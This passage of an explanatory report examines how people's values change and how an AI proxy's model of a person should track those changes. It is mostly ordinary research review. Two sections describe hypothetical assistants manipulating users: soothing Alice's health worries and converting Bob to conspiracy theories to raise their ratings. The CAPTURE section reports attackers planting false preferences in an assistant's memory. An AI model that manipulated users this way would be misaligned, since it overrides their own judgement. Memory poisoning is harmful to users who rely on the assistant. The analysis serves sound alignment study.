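Few people choose a war or a pandemic, so self-selection is less of a concern. The main question is whether the change lasts. Pop and David found the largest average change, 0.94 standard deviations, in conservation values after war or terrorism, but from only three samples. The next largest, 0.79, followed regional economic shocks and came from two samples.

*Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes two earlier studies of such events. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis gave more importance to security, tradition and power, and less to benevolence, universalism and self-direction. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the importance they gave it soon returned to its earlier level.

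Some pandemic effects faded even faster. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises a study of Polish adults which found that security and caring for others had become more important two weeks into the first lockdown. Both increases had shrunk by the fourth week, while increases in independent thought and in following rules remained. *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) compared 85 Slovenian business students before, during and after lockdown. All four broad groups of values became less important during lockdown, and conservation and self-transcendence then returned close to their earlier levels. Security rose in Poland, while conservation, which includes security, fell in Slovenia. Anyone who had permanently changed a value model in the first two weeks would probably have had to reverse some of the changes.

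### Averages that hide opposite movements

An average near zero can mean that nobody changed or that people changed in opposite directions. In *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses* (2026), 199 nurses rated what had mattered to them at work before their first pregnancy and what mattered at the time of the survey. For extrinsic values, which concern the external rewards of a job, the average difference was only 0.02 standard deviations, yet 58 nurses gave these values more importance than before, 74 gave them less and 67 reported no change. The nurses seem to have rated their earlier values from memory, and some of the differences will be noise.

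The police trainees may be another example. Their average score for security rose by only 0.17 points, but the correlation between their first and second scores was 0.12, compared with at least 0.53 for every other value. Based on the spread of the scores, a typical trainee's score changed by about 0.9 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly 57% of trainees moved up and 43% down. Bardi and colleagues had said they couldn't predict whether security would rise or fall, because police officers protect public safety while risking their own. The correlation is imprecise because the sample had only 39 people, and some of the movement is noise.

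Keskintürk acknowledges that changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the political study's averages too. The median person's answers moved by 0.14 over the years of the survey, far more than the 0.01 that a typical event explained. Much of that movement may be noise or have other causes, but the small average effects don't show that events leave individuals unchanged. An event is therefore a reason to ask the person again rather than adjust their model without asking.

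### Ruth becomes a carer

Suppose Ruth's mother moves in with her, and Ruth cuts her working hours to look after her. None of the studies above followed people who began caring for a parent. Even if one had found that carers become more benevolent on average, Ruth's supplier shouldn't simply raise her score. She may have taken on the role because she already cared more about family than her brother did.

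It is also not obvious how her votes will change. She might now support the levy to pay for a lift because her mother needs it, or oppose any new charge because she earns less. The supplier should ask about both access and cost. If a value seems to have changed, the supplier should also ask about the values that conflict with it, because *The structure of intraindividual value change* found in four longitudinal studies that when one value becomes more important, opposing values tend to become less important.

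Ruth's own answers can provide a rough comparison group. The supplier repeats 12 of her original questions that bear on care, access or money, and 12 that don't. She changes five answers in the first set and two in the second. Her usual inconsistency of 15% would produce about two changes in each, so caring may explain the extra changes in the first set. But if all 24 answers were equally likely to change, at least five of the seven changes would fall in the first set nearly one time in five. The supplier should ask again after nine months or more, and until then the proxy should refer votes on care, access or money to Ruth.

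### When to treat a new answer as settled

No study here tested waiting times directly, so the ones below are judgements. Bardi and colleagues note that earlier research found meaningful value changes over gaps of at least nine months and a less clear pattern over three months. The supplier can ask sooner if it treats the early answers as provisional.

| Event | What may shift | Strength of the evidence | Wait before treating a new answer as settled |
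|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to another country | Self-direction, power and the overall profile of values | Moderate; one study over 18 months, without a matching group who stayed | 12 to 18 months |
| First child | Views on gender roles and on work and family | Moderate for gender roles, though the direction varies; weak for other values | A year, with another check when the child starts school |
| Starting a degree or new occupation | Little on average; perhaps values tied to career plans | Good for self-selection; weak for socialisation | At least nine months |
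| First job after education | Trust in others and views on immigration | Moderate for opinions; hard to separate from growing up | A year, with a later check because some effects grow |
| Job loss | Concern for others and desire for stability | Weak and mixed | A year, and again after a return to work |
| Marriage, divorce or retirement | Little on average in political views | Good for averages; poor for individuals | At least nine months |
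| War or terrorist attack | Security and tradition | Good for a change at the time; weak for how long it lasts | Nine months after the immediate threat ends |
| Pandemic lockdown | Security, conformity and concern for others, in either direction | Moderate for short-term change; some of it fades within weeks | Several months after restrictions end |
| Becoming a carer for a parent | Unknown; ask about family, money, time and access | None from the studies above | At least nine months, and again if the care ends |

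## Telling a change of mind from ordinary inconsistency

To tell whether a person's new answer reflects a change of mind, we need to know how often they would contradict themselves even if nothing had changed. Two experiments on kidney allocation measured this by asking the same people about the same cases several times within about two weeks. People rarely contradicted themselves on easy cases but often did on hard ones. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind, especially on a hard question.

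### How often people contradict themselves

In the larger experiment, by Keswani and colleagues, 1,410 people took part, but the results cover only the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Sessions were about two days apart. Each had 60 pairs of patients, including six repeats that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients and their features each time to make the pairs harder to recognise.

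In the two easiest repeated pairs, seven of the eight features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

*Response stability* is the share of the time that someone gives their most common answer to a repeated case. A person who picks patient A on eight showings out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often on harder pairs. People who weighed more features or took longer to answer were also less stable.

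These figures understate how often two answers will differ, because either answer could be the unusual one. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will contradict themselves in 18% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller paper, found the same pattern. Its two studies ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 and 52 people. In the second study, people departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on hard ones. All but five of the 52 did so at least once.

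Haste doesn't seem to explain these inconsistencies. On the hard pairs, people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. They departed from it most often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. When a pop-up asked them to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may pick either one without any change in values.

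### Comparing the models fitted to each session

Repeated questions cover only a few cases. To use all 60 answers, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then had the models predict choices on 10,000 random pairs. *Model stability* is how far two of these models agree beyond what chance would produce:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

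If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. It fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but its value and the accompanying figure both indicate a decline.)

Two fitted models can disagree even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 choices don't determine the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who applied a fixed list of rules without error. In the second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Models of the same real person agreed on 79.6%, and models of different people on 73.4%.

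The researchers take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But real people also make slips, which the invented participants never did. Slips make the fitted models disagree too, so some of the gap is probably noise. A fairer comparison would have added errors to the invented participants' answers at the rate seen in real people.

### Four kinds of participant

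Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on weighing many features in much the same way |
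| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Went on weighing many features but shifted the weights between them |

"Unstable" here means only less stable than the median participant. The researchers propose three mechanisms: simplifying one's rule, applying a complicated rule unsteadily, and substantially reweighting the features. In the group that seemed to reweight the features, the total shift in weights reportedly rose strongly with each session (r = 0.74), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a running total of squared changes can never fall. That group also answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable models, so some of the apparent reweighting may be careless answering.

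Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on everyone's choices together. Much of this extra error is unavoidable because no model can predict random departures from a person's usual choices.

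A better sign of change is prediction error that grows as the training data gets older, because steady noise would keep the error constant. In the group unstable on both measures, error rose over later choices when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session. When it was trained on the second, the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. Growing fatigue could also explain this pattern. The experiment lasted only days, so it provides little evidence about how people's values change over a year.

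### A flip test for Ruth

Suppose Ruth's supplier rewrites the vaguest of her 60 survey questions, and she now changes 10% of her answers over a fortnight instead of 15%. A year later, she changes 12. If every answer has an independent 10% chance of flipping:

expected flips = 60 × 0.10 = 6

standard deviation = √(60 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 2.3

P(12 or more flips) = the sum, for k from 12 to 60, of C(60, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁶⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.015

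Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 60. Twelve or more flips would happen by chance about once in 70 tries, so Ruth seems to have changed some of her views.

The calculation is too simple, though, because flips cluster on hard questions. Suppose 36 of Ruth's questions are easy for her and her answers to them flip 2% of the time, while 24 are hard and her answers flip 22% of the time. The departures that Boerstler and colleagues found imply roughly these rates of difference between two answers. Ruth would still average six flips, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 1%, close to the first result.

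But it now matters which answers flip. Four flips among the hard questions would be fewer than the five we'd expect by chance, while that many among the easy ones would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The supplier's choice of questions also matters, because repeating only hard ones, 60 in all, would have produced about 13 flips even with no change of mind.

Answers can also flip together. For example, a large repair bill that morning might affect everything Ruth says about money. As an extreme case, suppose the 60 questions form 20 groups of three, and the answers in each group always flip together, with a 10% chance per group. The average is still six flips, but the chance of 12 or more rises to 13%.

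The 10% is an estimate. If it comes from a single retest in which Ruth flipped six answers, the supplier is comparing six flips with 12. If the two retests are independent, a rise at least that large would happen about one time in ten even if her flip rate hadn't changed. The test can give the supplier a reason to go back to Ruth, but it doesn't justify rewriting her model.

### Checking a single answer

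To find out which of the 12 answers reflect a change of mind, the supplier has to check them one at a time. For example, Ruth opposed the levy for the lift in 2025 and now supports it. The supplier can start by asking her again in the same sitting, with other questions in between. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a method that uses this kind of repetition. They assume that a reversal within one short session is an error, such as misreading the question or pressing the wrong button, while a person's true preferences may differ between sessions. They also allow each question to have its own error rate.

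The kidney data could also be used to separate the two kinds of reversal, since the repeats in the larger experiment appeared twice per session, but response stability counts both kinds together. Birnbaum and Wan also report that people reverse fewer choices between sessions that are close together. This suggests that preferences drift rather than being drawn afresh each day, which is another reason not to treat answers as independent.

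Next, the supplier can change the wording and the order of the options. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined people's ratings of AI responses and prompts. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. If Ruth supports "a lift for residents who can't manage the stairs" but opposes "a levy of £40 a month for a lift", her answer depends on which consideration the question brings to mind.

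Some people give inconsistent answers because they have no view to change. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. They classed 25 as answers with no real opinion behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The classification is partly interpretation, since it follows closely from the kind of content people were rating.

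Giving different answers when asked in two different ways doesn't prove that someone lacks a stable preference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices between a safe and a risky option with the values they put on each. Even under the paper's strongest assumptions, stable preferences combined with noise could produce half of all the possible combinations of results.

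If Ruth's new answer passes these checks, the supplier should wait and ask a third time. Under the settled-dispositions model, if a passing influence caused the new answer, it will have worn off by then and she will tend to return to her old one. The table below shows how much a further answer adds. It assumes that Ruth's answers depart from her underlying view 5% of the time, that these departures are independent, and that there is a 5% chance, before anyone asks, that her view has changed during the year.

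| Ruth's answers on the levy | Chance that she now supports it | Chance that she has changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| No in 2025, yes in 2026 | 67% | 33% |
| No in 2025, yes twice in 2026 | 97% | 49% |
| No twice in 2025, yes twice in 2026 | 95% | 90% |

A second "yes" makes it nearly certain that Ruth supports the levy, but it is still about equally likely that she changed her mind or that her original "no" was a slip. Either way, the stored answer is wrong and needs correcting. But a real change in how much Ruth cares about access would make other old answers doubtful too, so the most important questions are worth asking twice when the model is first built. The 2026 answers should also be far enough apart in time that a single mood can't explain both.

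### Reasons and related answers

Repeating a question can show that a person's answer has changed, but not why. In the kidney experiment, people in the two groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what they really cared about. People would make the same choices in either case, so collecting more choices of this kind won't show which explanation is right. Fatigue would be a reason to keep the earlier model, while a clearer sense of what they cared about would be a reason to adopt the later one.

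Ruth's support for the levy also has several possible explanations. She may care more about access than she did, have learned that the lift will cost less than she thought, or want to stop a neighbour from pestering her. The supplier needs to ask her why, because her reasons help predict her other votes and affect which confirmed changes the model should follow.

People's accounts of their own reasons aren't fully reliable. Participants who finished all five kidney sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched their choices least well in the groups with the most stable answers, probably because those people used few features but said more of them mattered. When participants ranked the features instead, the groups didn't differ significantly. It may be better to ask Ruth which consideration mattered most than how much each one counted.

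The supplier can then check Ruth's explanation against her related answers. If she says she has come to care about access, she should also be more willing to pay for a ramp or wider doors. If she says the lift is cheaper than she thought, her view on the ramp needn't change. A real change can be narrow, so an unchanged answer on the ramp doesn't prove that she is wrong about herself, but it is a reason not to record that she now cares more about access in general.

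None of these checks will catch a question that Ruth consistently misunderstands. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each rater can be consistent while answering a different question. The supplier has to ask Ruth what she thinks the question means.

### Signals from a running assistant

An assistant that Ruth uses every day gathers evidence without surveying her, but most of it is ambiguous. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of personal assistants built from more than a million records of social media activity from 200 users over 30 days. Nearly 64% of the records were posts that users had skipped. A skip may mean that the person disliked the post or was busy, so the researchers counted skips only when many similar ones came close together.

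The researchers treated an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change. To count as a long-term preference, an interest needed 20 points from explicit evidence, such as likes and saves (one point each), or 50 points from implicit evidence, such as lingering on a post (half a point each). A short-term interest needed only three points. The researchers chose these thresholds by trial on their own data.

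Among 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, 77% were reinforced, meaning the user kept returning to the subject. Another 13% were fading, 8% were emerging and 1% were bursts. Jiang and colleagues recommend giving fading interests less weight and treating a burst as temporary unless later activity supports it. Emerging interests are hard to identify because at first they look just like bursts.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often one person's values change. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user's activity from that pool. An interest that seems to fade may therefore belong to someone whose activity came up less often later in the month. What people see on social media also depends on the platform. And 30 days is too short to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, such as a change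 during a long holiday.

An assistant may fail to use the right evidence even when it has it. In one test, the user asked a question after a short-term interest had expired. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases when it kept a running written summary of the user, and in 51.4% when it looked up separately stored facts. A stored fact, such as that the user is practicing Spanish, can be relevant to a question but out of date.

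### Changes of context and corrupted memories

Sometimes two statements that seem to contradict each other are both true. Ruth may want strict noise rules on weeknights and none at the summer party. An assistant that replaces the first preference with the second will wrongly conclude that she wants no rules on weeknights. A contradiction can also come from someone else, for example if Ruth pastes in a neighbour's message calling the lift a waste of money and the assistant stores it as her opinion. In the worst case, someone deliberately plants a false preference.

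*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system designed to tell a change of mind from ordinary inconsistency. When a new statement contradicts a stored preference, the system can keep the old preference, add the new one, limit a preference to a particular context, or replace the old one. It can also set the new statement aside until more evidence arrives. When it is unsure which of these to do, it asks the user, up to about once every 12 interactions.

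The system stores lasting values, preferences tied to a context, and temporary goals separately, and lets temporary goals fade fastest. It replaces a lasting value only after repeated evidence, such as two clear statements by the user in different sessions. While it waits for more evidence, it doesn't let the new statement affect its answers, and it discards the statement after 14 days if nothing supports it.

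The researchers tested the system on 480 artificial conversation histories and compared it with simpler methods. The false changes in the table came from sarcasm, typing errors and weak evidence.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | False changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Accept only what arrives directly from the user | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| A simpler model trained on the same labelled examples | 82.1% | 12.4% |
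| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Favouring recent statements catches slightly more genuine changes but also produces over four times as many false ones. The simpler trained model performs nearly as well as CAPTURE, so most of the improvement comes from labelled examples of real and false changes rather than from the more elaborate design. CAPTURE's largest advantage was on changes of context, where it correctly limited the preference to its context 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a method that replaces an old statement whenever a new one contradicts it.

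Deliberate corruption is harder to detect. Hossain and colleagues prove that a rule that uses only a statement's recency and source must make errors when a false statement can imitate a genuine one in both. Asking the user avoids this limit because it adds new information. False preferences still affected CAPTURE's answers in 11.5% of attempts, and in 24.7% when the attacker could study the system beforehand.

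The researchers also replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks and had labelled its guesses about them as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or wrong. CAPTURE still beat the simple replacement method, but by a smaller margin. Participants labelled only the preferences the software had picked up, so the study can't measure how many real changes the software missed. The study also mostly concerned how people like an assistant to respond, which is easier to confirm than whether Ruth now puts access ahead of cost.

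## Deciding which changes the model should follow

Even when repeated questions have shown that a person's values have changed, whoever maintains a model of those values has to decide whether the model should adopt the change. Philosophers disagree about whether to follow the judgement of the person as they are now, as they used to be, or as they would be if they knew more. For someone who can still answer questions, the best default is to follow their present judgement, except where deception, pressure or the system itself may have caused the change. No argument proves that this default is right, but the alternatives have worse problems.

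### The present self

Suppose Ruth's supplier has confirmed that she now puts access ahead of cost, though in 2025 she put cost first. The simplest policy is to follow her current ranking, because she will pay the levy and live with the lift, and nobody can consult the Ruth of 2025. A wish also seems to stop mattering once the person has abandoned it. A man who wanted to drive trains as a boy has no obvious reason to become a train driver now.

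In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) calls the view that only present values count the Irrelevance of Past Values, and tests it on hard cases. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. The view implies that he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew answers that Bill's values probably haven't changed, and that fear is keeping him from acting on them, much as temptation can lead someone to eat a box of chocolates while still caring more about their health.

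Brenda, another atheist, sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. It moves her so much that she goes back every day, and she converts. On the way home, a car crash leaves her dying, and she calls a priest. Her request seems to express what she now values.

The distinction is useful but easy to abuse, since a family or a supplier could dismiss any change it dislikes as temptation. Pettigrew treats feeling torn as the sign of temptation, so the supplier can ask Ruth whether part of her still objects to the levy.

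A person's past values may still deserve some weight. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Blandine spent years practising music and studying for a fallback career when she would rather have been with friends. She has just lost interest in music, and her studying has earned her a university place in physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the values of the past selves who made those sacrifices, just as a granddaughter may consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who gave up a great deal for her education. But this argument shows only that Blandine is allowed to give those values weight, so the decision is still hers.

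### The earlier self

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives the best-known argument for holding someone to their earlier values. In its example, a young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

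Parfit thinks the wife might well feel bound to refuse. Most people believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to him or her. A smoker who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes, even if he later begs for them, is an exception because addiction impairs his judgement. But the middle-aged Russian's judgement is sound, so his wife can refuse him only if the man she made the promise to was, in some sense, someone else.

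Parfit defends that thought by comparing people to nations. A nation survives through continuity in its people and political system. When that continuity weakens, historians may divide its history into successive nations, such as medieval and post-imperial England. If a person survives through similar links of memory, character and intention, a large enough change can produce a later self with no authority over the earlier self's promises.

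Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the argument undermines itself. If the two selves are so distinct that the older man can't release his wife, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her, and nobody can say which is greater.

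The story gives even less support for holding Ruth to her old answers. The Russian asked his wife to resist his future self, whereas Ruth only described her views to an interviewer. Her answers are evidence of what she valued in 2025, and she never asked anyone to keep her that way. (If she had, the legal force of her request would be a separate matter.)

### A weighted combination

Pettigrew argues that people should choose on behalf of all their selves, much as the head of an organisation chooses on behalf of members who disagree. He calls the values someone holds at one time their local utilities, and he thinks people should act on their global utilities, which are weighted averages of the local ones.

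Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives an example. A man without children values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts a child, he will come to value life as a parent at 128. He gives his present self a weight of ¾ and his future self ¼:

parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

child-free: ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

So he should adopt, although he now prefers not to. Any weight above 1/30 on his future self would give the same result, because that self cares so intensely. This makes the method easy to exploit. Pettigrew starts from the intuition that a government shouldn't nudge such a man towards parenthood, but with these figures his finished test permits the nudge. A system that could make people care intensely about whatever it steered them towards would usually pass the test too.

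Much therefore depends on who sets the weights. Pettigrew lets the present self set them, within limits. Every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices, or a future self who will bear most of the consequences, may deserve more. People may also give less weight to selves they don't identify with.

Suppose Ruth went without holidays for years to help build up the cooperative's reserve fund. On a ten-point scale, she used to rate keeping the fund at 9 and spending it on a lift at 2. She now rates them at 5 and 7. If her past ratings have a weight of p and her current ratings have a weight of 1 − p, keeping the fund scores 5 + 4p and spending it scores 7 − 5p. The proxy should vote to keep the fund if p is more than about 0.22. Her ratings don't show whether p should be 0.1 or 0.3, and the calculation also assumes that a 7 meant the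 same to her both times.

Pettigrew suggests inferring people's weights from what they say and from their past choices, but admits that many people have never settled on any weights. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reset their weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. It would be simpler to ask Ruth how much her old commitment should count. Weighing then becomes a way of following her present self, who may choose to honour the past.

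### The better-informed self

Another approach is to follow what Ruth would want if she knew more and reasoned better. This works well for plain facts, such as the price of the lift, but it is harder to say what counts as better reasoning. Pettigrew describes someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but who cares much less about life in retirement than about life now. Some theorists would call this preference irrational and ignore it when working out what the person would want. Others would respect it and so reach a different answer.

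Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can find out what a perfectly informed person would want. One philosopher requires the ideal judge to be omniscient, and no general method can separate people's biases from their values by observing their behaviour. Correcting Ruth's factual errors and asking her again is the workable part of the idea, and it leaves the judgement to her.

### Values a person is still learning

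L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that change what people value and also teach them what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Paul argues that people can't decide whether to have such an experience in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much they would value it.

A model has the same difficulty. If Ruth were about to have such an experience, her supplier should trust the model's predictions less, and the proxy should let her decide whether to have the experience.

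Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work towards values they don't yet fully hold, such as a student who takes a class to learn to love music that still bores her. The student can't fully explain what is good about the music, because that is what she is trying to learn. Callard's main claim is that people can change their values rationally if they do it gradually, by their own efforts, and with a partial grasp of what they are aiming for. This is more hopeful than the view Carroll and colleagues attribute to both her and Paul, that decisions to change oneself have no rational basis.

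A model can easily get such a person wrong in two ways. If it is fitted to the student's past choices, it may correctly predict that she would rather skip tonight's concert, but a proxy that declined the ticket for that reason would be working against her hope of becoming a music lover. If it instead describes the music lover she hopes to become, a proxy using it would fill her evenings with concerts she can't yet enjoy, and she may never become that person.

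Pettigrew describes a similar case. Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has a better balance, would change him. A model of Giang needs to record both what he values now and how he wants to change. His proxy should let him decide how often to see Gail.

### Moral learning

Some changes in a person's values look like discoveries. Suppose Ruth helps a neighbour with bad knees carry her shopping up four floors, and decides she was wrong to think of the lift as a luxury. If she has learned something about what matters, the model should drop her earlier view, as it would any other mistake she had corrected.

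Pettigrew explains this reasoning with a theory he doesn't adopt, that people's values are estimates of what is objectively valuable. On that theory, we can assume that a person's present estimate already includes whatever was right in the earlier ones, so it would be a mistake to count those again. If we don't accept the theory, past values may still deserve some weight of their own.

Ruth's supplier can use part of this argument without settling the debate. Ruth can take proper account of her old view only if she still understands why she held it. If she can explain why she put cost first and why access now matters more to her, the change looks like learning. But if she has forgotten that several neighbours can barely pay their rent, her view may have changed only because she forgot.

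This test can't show that her new view is correct. Parfit's Russian might say in middle age that he has come to understand what he owes his children, while his younger self would call the same change corruption. Beck quotes a later version of the story, in which the young man asks his wife to regard her future husband as his "corrupted" later self. He is assuming that the change is for the worse, which is the point in dispute. A supplier that adopted only the changes it considered moral progress would put its own values into Ruth's model.

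### Alice, Bob and the eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues expressed these disagreements mathematically. Their opening example is Alice, who asked for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse it. They suppose the assistant's designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up truly content, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

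A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to earn rewards. Carroll and colleagues' version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, lets the rewards depend on a person who can change. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including their values, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the system
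- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the chance that action a leads to a new state of the world, s′, and a new state of mind, θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the rating that the person would give that step in state of mind θ

An action can therefore change the person who rates it. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. He rates the two actions as follows:

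| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

If Bob's outlook at each step determines that step's rating, a system that plans two steps ahead will do nothing, which scores 20, rather than show him the theories, which scores −100 + 100 = 0. A system that plans three steps ahead will show him the theories, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial objection and brings the total to 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

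Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, which differ in the values used to rate the system's actions. One of their test cases is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Notion | Whose values rate each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Turns Bob into a believer because he will then be easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it converts Bob even with only one step |
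| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps a believer believing, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still push Derek into poetry and gives up on helping people improve on their natural path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often leaves the system with nothing it may do |
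| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, which pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person's values |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

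Each notion either rewards influence that the person may object to or can leave the system almost useless. Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any other formula would always work. In their example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want the nudges then, but once energised she does, even for times when she will be tired again. Her ratings are identical to Bob's. Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the original Bob, but a formula that uses only these ratings must give the same answer in both cases.

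These tiny invented examples prove that failures can happen, but not how often they do. The comparison between Bob and Diana also depends on information that the numbers leave out, such as how each came to change. Carroll and colleagues reply that collecting all the relevant information would be very hard for a system that operates in many different situations. Ruth's supplier has an easier task because it can ask her what happened. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic that AI systems can reach acceptable compromises, since people manage to help friends whose values change even without a theory of how best to do it.

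### Marks of a legitimate change

To treat Bob and Diana differently, we need to know how their values changed. Several signs plausibly indicate that a change is legitimate, but each fails in some cases.

A person who can give reasons for a change has probably thought about it. But Brenda might only be able to say that a sculpture moved her, and her conversion still seems genuine. People can also invent good reasons afterwards. If Ruth can give reasons for a change, the supplier should count them in favour of following it, but it should not require her to be articulate.

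It is also a good sign when a change comes from better information, but many legitimate changes don't. Becoming a parent may change someone's values even if they had no false beliefs to correct. True information can also mislead, as it could if a neighbour who opposes the lift sends Ruth only reports of lifts that broke down.

Deception and pressure are the strongest reasons for the model not to follow a change. Influence alone is not enough, because people sometimes invite it, as Giang does. Pressure can come from circumstances as well as from people. Grinza and colleagues studied new parents who seemed to adjust their beliefs to fit arrangements they couldn't easily alter. Nobody had deceived them, but it is unclear how freely they came to their new views.

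Persistence helps to show that a change is real, but it is little help in judging whether the change is legitimate. Bob will keep believing conspiracy theories for as long as the system keeps showing them to him, and Brenda died before she could prove that her conversion would last.

The most popular test of whether the model should follow a change is whether the person approves of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge afterwards, with full information and clear thinking, that it had made them better off. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that when a nudge changes people's values, it also changes the standard by which they judge it, so they nearly always approve of it afterwards.

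Pettigrew illustrates the problem with Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there is no such risk. She would love the child she conceived now and be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a bad reason not to wait. People can also come to regret a choice because it changed their values. In another of Pettigrew's cases, writing a novel would raise the writer's literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it.

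Requiring approval both before and after the change is stricter, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a man values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting would leave him with a life he values at 12 instead of one he would have valued at 120. Under Pettigrew's weighted average, with the same weights as before, adoption scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. But if the man gives his future self less than about 7% of the weight, adoption scores higher.

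It is better to ask whether the person approves of how the change happened. Pettigrew similarly argues that people who want to direct their own lives may be glad of a choice but not that someone nudged them into it. Ruth's supplier can tell her everything it knows about what influenced her, then ask whether she stands by her new view. That would expose ordinary tricks, but someone manipulated thoroughly enough might approve of the manipulation too.

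### Limits on a system's influence

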